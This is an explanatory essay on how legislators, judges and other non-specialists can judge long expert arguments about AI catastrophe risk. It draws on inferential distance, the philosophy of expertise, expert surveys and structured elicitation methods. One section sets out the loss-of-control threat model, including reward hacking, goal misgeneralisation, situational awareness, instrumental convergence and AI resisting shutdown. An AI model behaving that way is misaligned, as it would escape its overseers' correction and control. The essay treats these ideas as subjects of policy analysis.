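# How legislators, judges and other non-specialists can assess long expert arguments about AI risk

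## What inferential distance is and why it troubles outsiders

Legislators, judges and other officials often have to act on claims they lack the training to check. A court may have to decide whether a chemical caused an illness, or a parliament whether a dam is safe, and they rely on toxicologists or engineers for the reasoning. Much of the time this works tolerably well, because the specialists agree or because events soon show which of them was right. Claims that artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe are harder to judge, because prominent researchers contradict each other about them, nobody can safely wait for the outcome before deciding, and the arguments depend on ideas that few people outside the field have encountered.

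A person in this position is a *novice*, someone who must decide a question without the training to settle it alone. Experts are novices outside their own fields, as a supreme court justice is about machine learning or a machine-learning researcher is about contract law. Some of the gap between novice and expert is information that the expert can state in a sentence. The harder part is *inferential distance*, the number of ideas and steps a listener must accept before a speaker's conclusion can make sense to them.

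### The idea and its origin

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on reasoning and an early advocate of taking AI risk seriously, set out the idea in *Expecting Short Inferential Distances* (2007). In his example, a biologist defends evolution to a physicist by saying that it is the simplest explanation. The physicist may know little biology, but has learned from the history of science, from Newton to Einstein, that simplicity counts for a great deal. Someone without that background will find the same remark mildly interesting at best, since simplicity has never seemed much help with office politics or a broken car. According to a short entry on the term on LessWrong, a forum for writing about reasoning and AI, the biologist would first have to explain to such a person what evidence is and why some kinds are worth more than others, and only then present the evidence for evolution. This explanation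 is unlikely to fit into a short conversation.

Inferential distance depends on the claim and on who is explaining it to whom. The same argument can be one step long for a physicist and a dozen for the physicist's neighbour, though these numbers are only illustrative because nobody can count the steps exactly. Yudkowsky complains that both sides expect the distance to be short. Speakers go back one step when they need to go back two or more. Listeners who hear a statement with no visible support conclude that the speaker is arrogant or crazy, and the speaker concludes that the listeners are idiots.

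Yudkowsky explains this in evolutionary terms. Humans evolved in bands of at most 200 hunter-gatherers, without writing, where everyone had the same background knowledge. Someone who found a new oasis had to tell the others where it was, but didn't have to explain what an oasis is or why they should drink from it. Speakers rarely said anything more than one step of reasoning beyond what listeners already knew, so someone who made a claim with no obvious support was probably lying or foolish. In Yudkowsky's account, people still react to each other as if that were true. This is a conjecture that the essay doesn't test, and a test would be hard to devise.

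### The curse of knowledge

Psychologists have tested a similar mistake by speakers. People who know something overestimate how many others know it, a bias called the *curse of knowledge*. In the best-known demonstration, in 1990, Stanford graduate student Elizabeth Newton asked people to tap the rhythm of a well-known song on a table while a listener tried to name it from the taps alone. According to Temple Law School's *Brain Lessons*, the tappers, who had the tune in their heads, predicted that listeners would succeed half the time, but listeners named only three songs out of 120, or 2.5%.

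Tapping is an extreme case, since hardly anyone could do well as a listener. Tullis and Feder (2022), in *The “curse of knowledge” when predicting others’ knowledge*, tested a more ordinary one. In the first of their four experiments, 131 students went through 40 trivia questions three times. Each time, they answered each question, saw the correct answer, and estimated what percentage of other students would know it without studying. A separate group of 100 students, who had not studied the questions, got 44% right on average. The first group's estimates averaged 53% in the first round and 57% in the third, while their own scores rose from 43% to 88%. They also became slightly worse at telling hard questions from easy ones, with the correlation between their estimates and the real difficulty falling from 0.55 to 0.49.

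These shifts are small, and a trivia question tests a single fact, so the experiment is a poor guide to how badly a scientist will misjudge a committee that has to follow a chain of reasoning. The explanation Tullis and Feder favour is more useful. Someone who has just struggled with a question can use that struggle to judge how others will fare, but loses this clue once they know the answer by heart. Pushing participants to rely less on their own knowledge did not make their estimates more accurate, and Tullis and Feder cite earlier studies in which explicit warnings, or rewards and penalties, also failed to remove the bias. Asking a witness to "keep it simple" may therefore not help much, because the witness has lost track of which parts are hard. Legislators have good reason to interrupt, since they can still tell when a part is hard to follow.

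The trivia and tapping studies did not test whether listeners take an unexplained step as a sign that the speaker is mad, though anyone who has watched a technical witness lose an audience will find that plausible.

### A missing step or a broken one

Yudkowsky was writing for people who explain things, and his example of evolution favors the explainer. Because evolution is true, a listener who doubts it must lack background. A novice weighing a disputed claim can't assume the claim is true. When a step in an expert's argument seems not to follow, it may be invalid, or it may depend on something the novice has never learned, and the novice can't tell which. Any speaker can also reply "you lack the background", including a crank or an honest expert who has made a mistake.

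In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) argues that a novice usually lacks some of the expert's premises and is badly placed to judge how strongly those premises support the conclusion. The novice also doesn't know most of the objections that other specialists would raise, or the answers to them. As a result, an argument with a flaw that every specialist knows about can look complete to a newcomer, while a sound one can seem to ignore an objection that specialists answered years ago.

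Goldman calls a statement *esoteric* when a novice cannot check whether it is true. Some esoteric statements use technical vocabulary, which at least alerts novices that they may be unable to judge them. Others use ordinary words, so a novice can understand them but still cannot check them. For example, "An advanced AI would resist being switched off" is easy to accept or dismiss too quickly because anyone can understand it.

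Disagreement among experts makes this harder. Goldman's *two-expert problem* is how a novice can be justified in trusting one expert over another when the two contradict each other and the novice knows too little about the field to test their claims. A juror with two conflicting eyewitnesses can find out who was at the scene and whose eyesight is good. The equivalent check for two computer scientists is much less clear. Another philosopher, John Hardwig, held that a layperson's reliance on an expert is necessarily blind, but Goldman thought novices can sometimes find reasons to trust one expert more.

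### An example: AI that escapes control

Consider the claim that advanced AI could escape its makers' control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines "loss of control" as a situation in which one or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. This is about as official as a definition in the field gets. Over 100 experts contributed to the report, as Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026) note in presenting it, and 29 nations, the United Nations, the OECD and the European Union each nominated a member of its advisory panel. To follow the usual case for the claim, a listener needs at least these ideas:

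- *Agentic capabilities*: a system can make plans and carry them out by itself, using tools, as well as answer questions.
- *Misalignment*: a system tends to behave in ways that conflict with what its developers, its users or society intend.
- *Reward hacking*: a system finds a shortcut that scores well in training or on a test without achieving the intended goal.
- *Goal misgeneralisation*: a system draws the wrong general lesson from its training, like the agent that learned to collect a coin from one fixed spot and, after researchers moved the coin, went to the spot anyway.
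- *Situational awareness*: a system can use information about itself and its circumstances, such as the fact that someone is testing it.
- *Instrumental convergence*: systems with very different final goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, self-preservation among them.

None of these six ideas is very difficult alone, but they are hard to absorb together in a ten-minute briefing, and some of the vocabulary is misleading. For example, Bengio and colleagues define "deception" purely by a system's observable outputs and their effects, without assuming that the system is conscious. A legislator who takes the word to imply a scheming mind has misunderstood the argument. Experts who understand the ideas well still disagree about the risk. Some think human extinction is a plausible outcome, while others think that AI will never acquire the necessary capabilities or that monitoring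 will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

Inferential distance also exists among people who work in AI. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with research or professional experience in AI, and 63% of them had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard of it. The less familiar respondents were with the idea, the more they tended to agree that people overstate the catastrophic risks. Safety researchers knew somewhat less than their colleagues about everyday machine learning. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the safety literature than from disagreement with its premises.

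That may be right, but the survey is weak evidence for it. Only about 10% of the people Field emailed replied. The correlation between knowing the term and rejecting "overstated" was 0.23, which accounts for roughly 5% of the variation in answers. The causation could also run the other way, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to learn the vocabulary. Half the sample (51%) also expected advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation, so some people who did not know the term were evidently familiar with part of the idea.

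Field also had each participant read one of four short texts, three of them warnings about technology and one an ordinary news article about AI. Opinions hardly changed with any of them. A few pages may be too little to cover the inferential distance, or the readers may have followed the argument and thought it was bad. One reader objected that the text extrapolated naively from a set of data points, which could be a sharp criticism or could come from not knowing the evidence behind the trend. If specialists' reactions are this hard to interpret, a senator's or a juror's will be harder.

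### What a judge must do and a legislator may do

Judges and legislators are both novices here, but a judge, unlike a legislator, has to rule. In an adversarial system, two parties bring a dispute, usually with their own experts, and the court decides on the record they have made, even when nobody knows the scientific answer yet. If the evidence is evenly balanced, the burden of proof determines who loses.

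A judge can sometimes keep a question out of a case. In spring 2026 a jury of nine in California heard Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, over whether it had betrayed its charitable mission. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told the lawyers that this was "not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence", SecurityWeek reported. She also barred one of Musk's expert witnesses, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, from discussing "extinction" or "catastrophe" scenarios, according to NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* (2026). The jury rejected the suit in May (Tabios, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). It could do this without deciding whether AI endangers humanity, but a court can't avoid that question when the danger is itself in dispute.

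Legislators have more freedom because they can usually put off a decision, choose their own advisers, and pass a measure without endorsing the claim. Existing and proposed measures already address loss of control. According to *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), California's Senate Bill 53 counts it among the critical safety incidents that developers of the most advanced AI should identify, respond to and report. A bill from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal would have the US Department of Energy evaluate how likely it is. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats it as a systemic risk that companies must assess and mitigate. A lawmaker could support any of these measures while doubting that the pessimists are right.

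Legislators' extra freedom also creates problems. Waiting is a bad choice if the danger is real and preparation takes years, but acting early may sacrifice benefits for nothing. Because there are distinguished people on both sides, a committee chair who chooses the advisers can more or less choose the advice. Legislators also answer to voters, who are novices too. A member who accepts a long argument after months of reading must defend the vote to constituents who have done none of that reading, and who are now as far from the argument as the member was at the start.

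### The pull of the insiders

With so little time, the obvious shortcut is to adopt the conclusion of the people who have thought longest about the question, without judging the argument. This is *deference*, and most people sensibly practise it with their doctors. It is attractive here because the people who have spent years on AI catastrophe know the ideas listed above, and the standard replies to common objections, better than many professors of machine learning do.

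Someone who finds the first few steps of the argument silly is unlikely to spend a career on the rest, so the people who know it best will mostly be those it convinced early. If they also share forums, funders, employers or training, they form an *insider community*, and counting them overstates the evidence their agreement provides. In Goldman's extreme case, followers believe whatever their guru believes, so the agreement of a thousand followers adds nothing to the guru's own word. AI safety researchers are far from that extreme, but Field's survey has a mild version of the problem. Its safety researchers strongly disagreed that people overstate the catastrophic risks, averaging 1.57 on a five-point scale of agreement, but there were only about ten of them, and most came from a single fellowship programme, which also funded the survey.

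The same caution applies to the industry professionals on the other side. They averaged 3.57 on that question, the highest of the three main groups in the sample, and people who build AI also have employers and incentives in common. If a lawmaker defers entirely to either group, the choice of group in effect determines the answer.

Five views of what a novice should do have serious defenders. One is to judge the experts instead of the argument, using evidence about their credentials, interests and past performance. Another is to ask many experts for probabilities and combine the answers, giving more weight to experts who have earned it. A third is to have opponents test each other's claims after agreeing on what evidence would favor one side over the other. A fourth is to brief a panel of ordinary citizens, who then question the experts, deliberate and report. A fifth is for officials to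 discount long arguments because they are long, and act on what someone can demonstrate.

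## First view: judge the experts, not the argument

On this view, a legislator or other novice who can't check an argument about AI should leave it alone and work out which expert is more likely to be right. Experts' degrees, employers, funders and past predictions are mostly public, and looking them up takes no training in machine learning. Philosophers have written most of the careful work on how to judge experts this way, including the best objections to doing so.

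### Five kinds of evidence

Goldman lists five things that a novice facing two contradictory experts might use:

- the arguments each expert gives, and how each handles the other's objections
- the agreement of other experts
- appraisals by third parties, including formal credentials
- the experts' interests and biases
- their track records

Goldman finds a problem with every kind of evidence novices can use to choose between experts, including the experts' arguments. Novices usually can't tell whether an expert's premises are true or whether a rebuttal is sound, but they can notice when one expert has a rebuttal for every piece of evidence the other offers and the other never manages to answer back. The first expert's superior knowledge would explain this pattern, but so would good coaching, so Goldman treats the inference as delicate. He trusts speed and polish even less. Grundmann, in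 *Experts: What Are They and How Can Laypeople Identify Them?*, gives debating skill no substantial weight because a quack may perform as well as a competent expert, or better.

Credentials are a form of agreement. A university awards a doctorate when a student has mastered the methods and facts that the examiners consider fundamental, so the degree shows that the student and the examiners agree about the basics. If a whole discipline is unsound, its degrees are not reliable evidence of expertise.

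Interests are easier to look up. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of studies sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. But often both experts have something to gain, and Goldman worries most about biases that a whole field shares. Researchers who compete for money and recognition may exaggerate how strong their evidence is, especially to outsiders. A novice who asks others in the field for a second opinion will hear the same exaggeration.

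He thinks track records may be the best evidence of the five. Novices can sometimes judge an expert's past answers without having the expert's knowledge, because a claim that only experts can assess today may be one that anyone can check later. Few people can work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but on that day everyone in the street will know. Someone who keeps getting such predictions right must have some special knowledge, and the people they train probably have some of it too. But nobody has a track record on human extinction, a juror can't research a witness's past predictions, and Grundmann adds that many disciplines make few predictions that a layperson could check.

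### What agreement is worth

It seems natural to side with the majority of experts. How much their agreement should count depends on how they reached it, as some simple arithmetic shows.

Suppose a novice thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false, which is odds of 1 to 1. An expert who is right 80% of the time then says it is true. The expert would say so with probability 0.8 if the claim were true and 0.2 if it were false, so the testimony multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.2, or 4. The odds are now 4 to 1, and the novice should be 80% confident. A second expert who is equally good and works independently multiplies the odds by 4 again, to 16 to 1, or about 94%. But if the second expert just repeats whatever the first one says, they would agree with the first whether or not the claim was true, so their testimony leaves the odds at 4 to 1.

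The starting point matters as well. A novice who began at 1% would be at only about 14% after hearing from both independent experts.

Goldman proves a more general version. The second expert's agreement adds something only if that expert is more likely to agree with the first when the first is right than when the first is wrong, so support is valuable when it comes from someone who would probably have caught an error. Even an expert who agrees with a colleague only 40% of the time adds nothing if that rate is the same whether the colleague is right or wrong. An expert who would agree 90% of the time when the colleague is right and 60% when the colleague is wrong multiplies the odds that the colleague is right by 1.5.

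A related formula applies when experts give numerical estimates and the novice averages them. Averaging n equally good estimates with independent errors divides the variance of the error by n. If the errors of every pair have correlation r, the variance falls by less, and the average is only as good as one from this many independent experts:

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

| Experts asked | Worth, if r = 0 | Worth, if r = 0.1 | Worth, if r = 0.3 |
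|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 9.9 | 3.3 |

If the correlation r between experts' errors is 0.3, a hundred experts count as about three independent ones, and adding nine hundred more makes almost no difference, because the total can never exceed 1/r. Experts who agree because they all got the answer right don't lower this total. For AI catastrophe, r is hard to estimate because nobody knows the true answer from which to measure the errors. The formula is a good reason to distrust long lists of signatures, but a committee can't use it to work out how far to discount a particular list.

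Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, objects that Goldman goes too far. Coady accepts that counting experts is often a bad idea, but denies that an opinion must be independent to carry any weight, and gives a qualified defence of going by how many experts are on each side. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey also argues that a dependent opinion can count, and Barnett, in *Belief Dependence*, illustrates her point with a logic exam in which Chad copies Beth's answer. If he copies blindly, an onlooker learns nothing new from his answer. If he first made sure that Beth is good at logic, his decision to copy her is evidence that she is reliable, even though he did none of the logic himself.

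The disagreement is narrower than it looks, because all sides agree that blind copying is worthless. Goldman also allows that a second expert's agreement can count even when it derives from the first expert's opinion, as long as the second examined that opinion critically. A machine-learning professor's agreement with a safety researcher's fears counts for much more if the professor first tried hard to refute them than if the professor signed a letter because a respected colleague had signed it.

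Barnett proposes a test that a novice can use, which is to ask whether the experts' agreement was predictable. Suppose millions of people judge the sex of chickens by one method and one woman uses another. Both methods are 90% reliable and never misapplied. If she says a chicken is female and the millions say it is male, the odds are even, because once one of the millions had answered, everyone knew what the rest would say. Wright (2024), in *The Value of Independence between Experts*, makes a similar point about committees. Ten identical experts who decide separately are in effect checking the same evidence ten times, so a panel also needs members with different skills and background knowledge. For a legislator, the most informative witness may be the one whose employer and training made the opposite testimony more likely.

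### A checklist for citizens

In *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, Anderson (2011) is much more hopeful than Goldman. She argues that anyone with a high-school education and web access can judge scientific testimony well enough for democratic purposes, by assessing the scientists' expertise, honesty and responsibility, then checking whether the trustworthy ones agree.

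She ranks expertise on a ladder with eight rungs. Laypeople are at the bottom, followed by people with a science degree, scientists with doctorates in other fields, and outsiders with a relevant skill, such as statisticians. Above them are people with doctorates in the field, active researchers, researchers whose findings others build on, and, at the top, the field's leaders, recognisable by signs such as major prizes. The weight of testimony rises most steeply over the top three rungs.

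Signs of dishonesty include conflicts of interest, past fraud, cherry-picked data and persistent misrepresentation of opponents. Irresponsible experts avoid peer review, take their ideas to the press before their colleagues have seen them, or repeat a claim after someone has publicly refuted it. In her example, a man who rejects evolution says that there are no transitional fossils. A palaeontologist describes a series of them leading from a four-legged land animal to the modern whale, and the man repeats his claim. People can see that he hasn't answered without knowing any palaeontology. But this test only catches crude evasion, because he would have passed it if he had replied, falsely, that two of the animals were reptiles.

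Anderson tries the method on climate change, starting from Wikipedia as an ordinary reader might. Within a few clicks she finds a survey of the scientific literature in which 75% of papers endorsed human-caused warming or took it for granted, 25% dealt with methods or ancient climates, and none rejected it. The method works well in this easy case. Where there is no consensus yet, she advises laypeople to suspend judgment.

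That is reasonable advice about what to believe, but legislators also have to decide what to do. Passing no law on advanced AI until the scientists agree is also a policy choice.

### When only experts can recognise experts

Some fields have neither the track record nor the broad consensus of climate science. In *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, Nguyen asks what a field needs before outsiders can tell who is good at it. Some fields produce results that anyone can judge. If a car starts, the mechanic did something right. Particle physics doesn't produce such results, but nuclear engineers depend on it, and anyone can see whether a reactor works. The engineers' success therefore gives outsiders a reason to trust the physicists. A *cognitive island* is a field with no such test and no link to a field that has one, so a complete novice can't identify its experts. Nguyen considers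 morality and aesthetics the most likely examples.

Nguyen argues that people with some competence of their own can still use experts on an island, for instance by noticing that a friend keeps producing better arguments than theirs. But they may choose advisers who share their faults, and whose advice then makes those faults worse. Nguyen calls this a *runaway echo chamber*, and it can happen to people who are neither lazy nor malicious. Two opponents on an island also can't settle their dispute by appointing a referee, since each will think a different person is qualified.

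Outsiders can check some of the expertise relevant to AI risk. Anyone can see that a chatbot works, so the people who build chatbots evidently know how to build them. But experts disagree about whether this knowledge extends to the behaviour of much more capable systems that don't exist yet. Nguyen calls a field a "cognitive swamp" if tests of expertise exist but are difficult and obscure for outsiders, and that seems about right for AI risk.

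In *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, Levy (2024) thinks philosophers should stop trying to solve the problem. He agrees that the cues are the right ones, but argues that applying them takes the expertise they were supposed to replace. Independence, for example, is hard to judge because scientists constantly and properly rely on each other's work. How much reliance is too much varies by field, so only someone who knows the field can tell healthy trust from groupthink. Credentials fail differently, because determined dissenters recruit people who have them. Those who cast doubt on mainstream science found an ally in Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences.

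Levy argues that people use the cues to extend trust they already have. Someone who trusts universities will trust a professor, while someone who trusts rival institutions will trust the people those institutions honour, and both may be following the checklist conscientiously. He says a cue that could easily settle a dispute would usually have done so already, so the cues don't help in long-running disputes. He would rather improve the signals, so that reliable sources reach more people and widely trusted institutions endorse well-tested claims.

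This argument is strong for lone citizens facing skilled opponents, but weaker for a legislature, which can hire scientific staff, demand that witnesses disclose their funding and question them under oath. Levy also accepts that reminders to check credentials and funding sometimes help. These checks can still expose a witness who has no relevant training or an undisclosed funder, and committees sometimes hear from such witnesses.

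Track records can mislead even when everyone can see them. Huang's *Track Records* describes a computer simulation in which imperfect reasoners tried to estimate how biased a coin was. Each reasoner tossed the coin once a round and could see how well the others had predicted the tosses so far. When they used only their own tosses, the reasoners with the highest standing became the most accurate. When they also moved towards the views of the best performers, the group as a whole became less accurate, and standing became a much poorer guide to accuracy. A few reasoners had been lucky early on, the others copied them, and soon everyone's views were too similar to tell good judges from bad by their records.

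In the simulation, the group was much more accurate when it waited 50 rounds before listening to anyone. Real science is more complicated than tossing a coin, so the result shows only that this can happen. Still, a field with few settled predictions and a handful of famous early voices resembles the simulation's first rounds.

### The cues applied to AI risk

Non-specialists can't settle the question by comparing the experts' eminence, because equally eminent experts disagree. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, for their work on neural networks, and all three are on Anderson's top rung. Hinton and Bengio warn that AI could lead to human extinction, while LeCun has repeatedly dismissed the idea. Hinton has since also won a Nobel Prize, but he won it for decades-old work on how to make networks learn, and it is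 hard to see why that should make him a better judge than LeCun of whether future systems will obey people.

Anyone using the ladder also has to decide which field is relevant. A professor who publishes at the main machine learning conferences ranks high, above many safety researchers, if the field is machine learning, but is an outsider with a useful skill if it is AI safety. In Field's 2025 survey, most respondents had either never heard of instrumental convergence or only heard of it, which suggests that many experts on the technology lack expertise in the argument. AI safety is also a young field, with relatively few of the prizes and senior posts that mark the top rungs in other fields.

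An expert's interests can be a reason to give the same statement more weight or less. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Because the statement invites regulation, one can read it as testimony against their own interest and give it extra weight. It can also be read as advertising for a very powerful product, or as support for rules that large companies can afford and small ones can't. Critics of the warnings have interests too. LeCun was for years the chief AI scientist at Meta, which had strong reasons to avoid restrictions on the models it gave away. Safety researchers often depend on donors who already believe in the danger. Hinton left Google in 2023, saying that he wanted to speak freely, so money is a less obvious explanation for his warnings, though pride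 or honest error remains possible. These interests are a reason to trust everyone's confidence a little less, but they don't show which side is right.

Surveys of researchers are the nearest thing to a headcount of expert opinion. The best known, now mainly of historical interest, is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Katja Grace and colleagues. It reports answers given in late 2023 by 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. One question asked how likely it was that future advances in AI would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% and the mean about 16%, so a minority gave much higher figures than the rest. Other respondents were asked only about catastrophes caused by human inability to control AI. Their median was 10%, and the figures are evidently rough,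 since the narrower question got a higher answer than the broader one that includes it.

About 15% of the people Grace and colleagues contacted took part, and those who worry about AI may have been more willing to answer. The respondents also read many of the same papers and work for many of the same employers. If their errors had a correlation of only 0.1, the average of all 2,778 answers would be about as accurate as the average of ten independent ones. Field's survey is newer, but it is far too small to replace Grace's, and it measured agreement with statements about risk instead of asking for probabilities.

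The 2023 survey shows that concern about extinction is not confined to people who work on AI safety. Most people who publish at the big AI conferences don't work on safety, yet a typical respondent put the probability at 5%, a risk nobody would accept of a bridge collapsing. But 5% is also far from the view that disaster is likely. The survey therefore gives a legislator good grounds for rejecting both the claim that only cranks worry about extinction and the claim that the experts expect it.

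Yudkowsky does expect it, and the argument over whether to defer to him shows how hard track records are to use. In 2022 he wrote that humanity was almost certain to lose control of AI and die, and many readers took his confidence as evidence. Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, argued in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022) that they were giving him too much weight. In 1999 Yudkowsky had expected nanotechnology to arrive by 2010 and to wipe out humanity by default. In 2001 he thought his own small team would build a superhuman AI between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. Garfinkel thought these predictions suggested a habit of dramatic and overconfident forecasting.

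Yudkowsky's defenders had reasonable answers. He was about 20 when he made the nanotechnology prediction, and he later repudiated much of his early thinking. Garfinkel had deliberately chosen failures and said his list was not balanced. It left out that Yudkowsky was writing about the dangers of advanced AI long before most AI professors took them seriously. Some defenders also said that readers should judge his arguments and ignore his biography, but that is sound advice only for specialists.

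Yudkowsky did better on a later prediction. Around the start of 2022 he gave at least a 16% chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who is less pessimistic, gave 8%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. Because 16% is twice 8%, this should double a novice's confidence in Yudkowsky relative to Christiano on how quickly AI would learn mathematics. It is much weaker evidence about whether AI will kill everyone, and people disagree about how far a good record on short-term questions carries over to that one.

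The cues therefore point to different people. Yudkowsky has no university degree, which puts him at the lowest level of Anderson's hierarchy, yet few people have spent longer on the question. A committee that cares most about independence from the insider community should listen to ordinary machine-learning researchers, though many of them have never studied the argument. If it cares most about familiarity with the argument, it should call safety researchers, though their agreement was the easiest to predict. Choosing between these groups means deciding whether AI catastrophe is mainly a question about engineering or about the behaviour of systems that nobody has built, which the experts also disagree about.

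## Second view: ask many experts for numbers and weight their answers

A committee that can't decide which experts to trust can put the same questions to all of them and combine the answers. *Structured expert elicitation* is a procedure for doing this, with rules about who answers, in what form, whether the experts may talk to each other, and how the organisers combine the answers. On this view, a legislator learns more from such an exercise than from a hearing, where a confident or eloquent witness has an advantage. Some versions also test the experts on questions whose answers the organisers can check, and give less weight to those who do badly, whatever their reputation.

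Asking experts for numbers also reveals disagreements that a committee would otherwise miss. Two witnesses may both call a catastrophe "a real possibility" when one means a 1% chance and the other means 40%.

### Delphi, SHELF and IDEA

Suppose a committee wants to know how much money Americans will lose to cybercrime in 2031, and it has ten experts to consult. The oldest of the common methods is Delphi, which researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed in the 1950s. It works by questionnaire:

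1. Each expert privately sends the coordinator an estimate, with reasons.
2. The coordinator sends everyone a summary of the estimates and the main arguments, without names.
3. The experts reconsider and answer again.
4. After a few rounds, or once the answers stop moving, the coordinator reports the median and the spread.

In a Delphi survey, nobody knows who said what, so a famous expert can't sway the others by rank. But everyone can see where the majority stands, and some will move towards it without having learned anything. A committee that receives a Delphi result should therefore ask for the first-round answers too.

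SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, relies on discussion. The experts first make their judgements alone. Each might name a figure that the true value is equally likely to be above or below, then divide the range on each side in the same way. A facilitator shows the group how the answers differ and leads a discussion, and the group then settles on a single set of probabilities. Gosling (2018), in *SHELF*, describes the aim as consensus, but ten experts on AI will rarely end up with the same opinion. They are therefore asked to agree on what an imaginary "rational impartial observer", as O'Hagan (2023) puts it in *Expert knowledge elicitation with SHELF*, would believe after listening to them all. A pessimist and a sceptic can both accept the result without giving up their own views. Much depends on the facilitator, who has to stop the group from simply adopting the most forceful expert's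 view.

In the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), experts investigate the question and answer privately, discuss their reasons, and then answer privately again. The organisers combine the second answers with a formula, often a plain average. *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020*, which used IDEA to pick out emerging issues in biological engineering, kept the scores anonymous in both rounds. Its participants used the discussion to agree on what terms meant, and did not try to reach a consensus on the answers. IDEA seems the best fit for a dispute as polarised as the one over AI, because nobody has to concede anything in front of colleagues.

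These methods are in ordinary use. SHELF's *Reading list* points to guidance from the European Food Safety Authority that covers SHELF, Delphi and a fourth method, Cooke's. *A primer on expert elicitation with IDEA* (Jiang, Baribeau and colleagues, 2026) is written for people who run trials on rare diseases. Even so, Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) complained in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* that expert judgement in their own field, natural resource management, often came from informal and largely untested procedures, a description that also fits legislative hearings.

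### Cooke's classical model

Delphi, SHELF and IDEA can all give good and bad judges equal weight. Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, designed his "classical model" in the 1980s to tell them apart. Experts answer the main questions along with test questions from their own field, whose answers only the organisers know or will soon learn. In one elicitation at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella in 2016 (the answer was 200).

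For each question, the expert gives three numbers, the 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles. The expert thinks there is a 5% chance that the true answer is below the first number, a 50% chance that it is below the second, and a 95% chance that it is below the third. The three numbers divide the possible answers into four intervals. If the expert's probabilities are right, the true answers should fall into these intervals in the proportions p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05) over many questions.

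*Calibration* is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. To score it, the analyst counts the share s of true answers that fell into each interval and calculates how far s is from p, using a measure called relative entropy:

I(s, p) = Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)

With N test questions, the score is the upper tail of a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom:

calibration = P(χ² ≥ 2N × I(s, p))

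This is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would, through bad luck alone, stray at least this far from the expected proportions. With ten test questions it works out as follows:

| True answers in the four intervals | 2N × I(s, p) | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| 0, 5, 5, 0 | 2.11 | 0.55 |
| 1, 6, 2, 1 | 2.98 | 0.39 |
| 2, 3, 3, 2 | 6.22 | 0.10 |
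| 4, 1, 1, 4 | 27.25 | 0.000005 |

The top-row expert's ranges were supposed to contain the truth 90% of the time and did so eight times out of ten. That is the best possible score on ten questions, because a perfect match would require half an answer to fall into an interval. The bottom-row expert's ranges missed the truth eight times out of ten, so that expert is severely overconfident.

An expert could avoid misses by giving enormous ranges, so the model also has an information score. The analyst takes a range wide enough to cover everyone's answers, with a margin at each end, and works out the share rᵢ of it that each of the expert's four intervals takes up. The score for one question is

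information = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / rᵢ)

and the analyst averages it over the questions. On a scale from 0 to 100, an expert who answers 30, 50 and 70 scores 0.55, and one who answers 40, 50 and 60 scores 1.14. An expert's weight is then proportional to

calibration × information, or zero if calibration is below a cut-off.

The analyst often sets the cut-off at whatever level gives the combined forecast the best score. The calibration score affects the product much more than the information score does. If the expert in the top row had an information score of 0.55 and the expert in the bottom row had 1.14, the top expert would still get tens of thousands of times as much weight.

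Finally, the analyst averages the experts' probabilities using these weights. Averaging their quantiles would be easier, but it can give very inaccurate results. If one expert is 90% sure that a quantity lies between 0 and 1 and another is 90% sure it lies between 10 and 11, averaging the end points gives a range of 5 to 6, which both consider very unlikely. In the ground beef question, the average of 48 experts' middle estimates was 533, while the middle of their combined distribution was close to the true value of 200.

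Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, warn against reading too much into small differences in calibration. With only ten questions, the chi-square formula is a poor approximation. They describe two experts whose answers were identical, except that four of one expert's middle estimates were exactly right. The model counts an exact hit in the lower interval, so this expert scored 0.39 while the other scored 0.83. Hanea and Nane would call both well calibrated, but the formula would give the less accurate expert roughly twice the weight. They recommend at least 15 test questions.

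### Does weighting improve the answer?

Many experts do badly on these tests. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, looked at 530 experts from 49 studies who answered questions about their own subjects. About three quarters had calibration scores below 0.05, the usual threshold for rejecting a hypothesis in statistics.

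Weighting may not help, because the experts who did well on the test questions may just have been lucky. People turn to experts when they can't measure something, so researchers can seldom check a study's forecasts. Instead, they hold back some of the test questions, calculate the weights from the rest, and see whether the weighted combination beats a simple average on the questions they held back.

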